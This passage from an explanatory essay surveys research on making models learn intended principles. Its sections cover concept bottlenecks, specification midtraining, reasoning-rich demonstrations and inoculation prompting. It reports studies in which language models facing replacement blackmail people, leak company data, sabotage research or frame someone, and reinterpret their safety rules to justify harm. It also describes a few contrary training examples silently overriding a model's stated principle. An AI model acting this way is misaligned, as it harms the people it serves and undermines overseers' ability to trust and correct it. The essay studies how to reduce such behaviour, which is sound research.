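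Marks show a model which parts of an image matter, but not which features of those parts. The shape and the fur of a cat occupy much the same pixels, so marking the background as irrelevant wouldn't stop a network from relying on fur. Marking the sky as irrelevant wouldn't be enough to stop a network from relying on sunshine in the tank photographs either, because sunshine also lights the trees and the tank.

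Concept labels avoid this difficulty. In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues studied concept bottleneck models, which first predict properties chosen by people and then predict the label from those properties alone. For a bird, the properties might include wing colour and beak shape. This excludes any rule that those properties can't express. When the researchers changed the backgrounds in the test pictures, an ordinary network named the wrong species more than 60 per cent of the time, and the concept models did so about half the time.

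That is a real improvement but still a poor result, probably because the part of the model that predicts wing colour can itself use the background. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that the exact value of a property's score, say 0.81 rather than 0.83, can also carry clues to the label that have nothing to do with that property. The method also takes a lot of work, because someone has to choose the properties and label every training example with them. If the list omits a property the model needs, the model will do badly.

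### Two reasons to prefer cream cheese

Explaining a principle once may take less work than marking every example. Developers of language models often write a specification, a document that describes how they want a model to behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model trains on documents about its specification before training on any demonstrations. This happens during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and the documents resemble ordinary pretraining text rather than conversations.

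The demonstrations in their simplest experiment were conversations in which an assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. These preferences were consistent with a general preference for cheap and accessible things, a preference for things associated with American culture, or no wider value at all.

The researchers wrote two specifications that explained the same cheese preferences, one by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, on documents about the first specification and another copy on documents about the second. They then fine-tuned both copies identically on the cheese conversations.

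The researchers tested the models on subjects that the cheese conversations didn't cover. The model trained on the affordability documents consistently preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The one trained on the pro-American documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents and on following instructions in general, but not on the cheese conversations, expressed these values less.

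The documents clearly influenced the models' values, but there are two ways they could have done so. They might have changed what the models learned from the cheese, or they might simply have made the models more pro-American, whatever came afterwards. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, separated these possibilities. Let T be how strongly a model expresses the value. They calculated

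T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

Suppose T is 0.40 with neither kind of training, 0.60 with the documents only, 0.45 with the cheese training only and 0.65 with both. The result is 0.65 − 0.45 − 0.60 + 0.40 = 0. Both kinds of training raised T, but the cheese training raised it by 0.05 with or without the documents, so the documents didn't change its effect.

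Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models with both values, giving twelve results. Six were clearly positive, one was barely positive, and five could not be distinguished from zero. Llama, the model in the original experiment, scored 0.16 for pro-American values and −0.04 for affordability, which was within the range of chance. Each result came from a single training run and an approximate copy of the original method, so some of the variation may be noise. Even so, the cheese experiment supports the claim that documents can give a model a value much more strongly than the claim that they reliably change how the model interprets examples.

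### A principle against a few contrary examples

Baines and colleagues found a stronger effect in a larger experiment, in which a model had to assign ships' crews to voyages for an invented trading company. The model could choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter that had rules about qualifications and whose turn it was, but none about cost. The fine-tuning data contained 8,192 assignments for which both principles selected the same crew.

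When only these examples followed midtraining, the midtraining largely determined the outcome. GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, was tested on cases where the two principles conflicted. It followed the charter in 90 per cent of them if its midtraining documents had described the charter, and chose the cheapest crew in 92 per cent if they had described maximising profit.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with assignments that favoured the other principle. The model trained on the charter documents followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, and the one trained on the profit documents chose the cheapest crew 46 per cent of the time. In ordinary conversation, the charter-trained model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its principles wouldn't have exposed the change.

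The model may not have made a mistake. After the replacement, "choose the cheapest crew" fitted all 8,192 examples, while the charter fitted only 8,028. If the 164 examples that contradicted the charter were correct, the model learned what they showed, much as the CoinRun agents did when a few training levels had the coin elsewhere. But if those examples were mistakes, they outweighed documents containing 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Midtraining determined which principle the model learned when two fitted the examples equally well, but it did little to preserve that choice once a few examples fitted only the other principle.

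The benefit of training on the documents also extended only partly to rules that no demonstration had used. In a further test, the fine-tuning examples illustrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. Training on the charter documents raised GLM's rate of following the other two clauses from 19 to 53 per cent, and that of the smaller Gemma 3 27B from 26 to 37 per cent. Both gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents containing worked cases under those two clauses with general descriptions of models following them.

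### Rules and explanations for AI agents

Li and colleagues also tried midtraining on a more serious problem. In a set of tests called agentic misalignment, a language model handles a company's email and discovers that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data. The researchers wrote a specification that explained, among other things, why a fear of being shut down can distort judgement. They midtrained models on documents about this specification, then fine-tuned them on conversations of one question and one answer.

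The table shows the percentage of tests in which two Alibaba models took a harmful action. The middle column shows results for the comparison method, which fine-tunes the models on conversations that include the assistant's written reasoning, but not on the documents.

| Model | Before this training | Conversations with reasoning, no documents | Documents and conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68 | 48 | 5 |
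| Qwen3-32B | 54 | 14 | 7 |

The advantage over the comparison method was very large for one model and modest for the other. With enough conversations, the comparison method caught up on Qwen3, and both methods brought harmful actions close to zero. Documents seem most useful when demonstrations are scarce. After midtraining on 41 million tokens, the researchers needed 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples for a similar result, depending on the model and the type of example.

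Baines and colleagues tested the released models themselves and got similar figures. They also found the same weakness as in the trading company. When they reversed 2 per cent of the demonstrations, harmful actions by Qwen2.5 rose from 6 to 31 per cent. Without the documents, the figure was 65 per cent, so the documents limited the damage but didn't prevent it.

Li and colleagues compared three versions of a specification with the same five core rules. One had only the rules, one added the reasons for each, and one added more detailed rules until it was as long as the version with reasons. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour, but they differed more in how often a model reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20 per cent of cases with the bare rules, 12 per cent with the detailed rules and 2 per cent with the reasons.

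This is a practical form of Kripke's point that a rule can always be read another way. A learner given the reason for a rule still can't exclude every other reading, but it can reject those that would defeat the rule's purpose, including ones the rule's author never thought of.

### Demonstrations that include reasons

People can also include reasons in the demonstrations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this at Anthropic on the company's model Claude Sonnet 4. In three tests where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, it took the harmful option in 22 per cent of cases on average.

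The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 demonstrations in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and didn't give in. This reduced the rate at which the model took the harmful option only to 15 per cent. They then made new demonstrations by instructing the assistant to think carefully about ethics and openness, and deleted that instruction before training. The assistant still refused, but it discussed its values more often in its answers. After training on the best of these sets, the model took the harmful option about 3 per cent of the time.

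An assistant that declines to blackmail an engineer might be following a principle, or it might just be doing its assigned task. If it discusses why blackmail would be wrong, the second explanation fits less well. This would explain the difference between 15 and 3 per cent, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because the instruction changed more than whether the answers gave reasons. The new answers may also have been more careful or better written.

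A second dataset has the same problem. In it, the user rather than the assistant faces an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gives advice. Training on about 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced the rate of harmful actions to around 1 per cent, the same rate achieved with 85 million tokens of demonstrations from situations like the tests. As one step in making the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, Anthropic's specification for Claude. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the rate was 19 per cent. The rewriting evidently mattered, but it could have improved the reasoning, the advice or both.

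Variety alone also helped. The researchers took training conversations in which users made harmful requests, and added more varied instructions and descriptions of software tools that the model never needed. Test results then improved faster. A model that has only refused harmful requests in plain conversation might have learned to refuse only there, and including unused tools provides evidence against that rule without any explanation.

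Anthropic designed the training, the tests and the model, so independent replication would be valuable. Google DeepMind's work on Gemini offers some support, though it was also testing its own model. Fine-tuning on conversations that displayed desired traits improved results on all four safety tests. Midtraining improved results on most of them, but only after many weeks of failed attempts. The early versions could list the traits but didn't reliably display them.

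### Explaining away an unwanted habit

Sometimes the available examples show behaviour the developer doesn't want. She can rewrite the examples, or she can give the model another explanation for that behaviour. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) take the second approach. During training they add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and afterwards they remove the instruction.

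In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned to do both. They then trained on the same answers with "You always speak in Spanish" before each example. The resulting model, prompted without that instruction, replied in English and still often used capitals. When the training instruction asked for capitals instead, the model replied in ordinary Spanish.

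The training answers fit both "always use Spanish" and "use Spanish when told to", and the added instruction makes the second rule easier to learn. GPT-4.1 already uses Spanish when told to, so the Spanish in the answers produces little error and training changes the weights little in response. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so they still produce error, and training teaches the model to use them by default. The same process kept Shah and colleagues' networks from learning the slabs, but here the developer uses it deliberately.

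Tan and colleagues also applied the method to the insecure code that made GPT-4o misbehave widely. When "You are a malicious, evil assistant" preceded each training example, models still learned to write insecure code but misbehaved much less elsewhere. An instruction that mentioned writing code but not the flaws did not reduce the misbehaviour. This fits the earlier control, in which users asked for insecure code. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), proposes choosing the instruction that, before training, most strongly produces the unwanted behaviour.

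The method needs only a sentence, but the developer has to know what she wants to exclude. The unwanted behaviour can also still appear in some circumstances. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on data that can lead a model to identify as Adolf Hitler. Models trained without an added instruction gave harmful answers 11 per cent of the time. Models trained with one did so 2 per cent of the time in the ordinary test, but 13 per cent of the time under some other prompts.

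Such models seem to learn "misbehave when the prompt is like this one", but the examples don't determine which prompts are similar enough. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt brings back more of the behaviour when the internal activity it produces is closer to that of the training instruction. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word as the signal and found that even a prompt negating the instruction often brought the behaviour back. The developer is therefore left with a different ambiguity, though usually a less harmful one.

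### Whether reasons are only more data

These additions are arguably still just examples. A network learns from documents and stated reasons in the same way it learns from labels, through small changes to its weights. It can use an instruction only if earlier training has connected the words with the right behaviour.

An experiment by Tan and colleagues supports this. They trained a small model to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". (These are not the Alice and Bob who answered multiple-choice questions.) They then fine-tuned it on answers in capitalised Spanish. Putting "You are Bob" before these answers limited the learning of Spanish about as well as asking for Spanish directly. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. Neither sentence mentions a language or capital letters, so both worked through an association that the model had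 learned from examples.

Baines and colleagues also found that later examples can weaken what a model has learned from descriptions. They invented a programming language, "Python 4", and trained GLM-4.5-Air on documents about its rules. The model then followed four of the rules in about 75 per cent of tests. After fine-tuning on 1,024 examples, most of them programs that illustrated four other rules, it followed the first four in about 50 per cent of tests.

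The objection is therefore right about how a network comes to use a reason, but a reason can still be worth more than another label, because it is evidence about the rule itself and not just about one case. The instruction "mark the vehicles, whatever the weather" separates "tank" from "sun" even if no photograph shows a tank under cloud. In the trading company experiment, the 8,192 ambiguous assignments were the same for both models, and the documents determined which principle each model followed.
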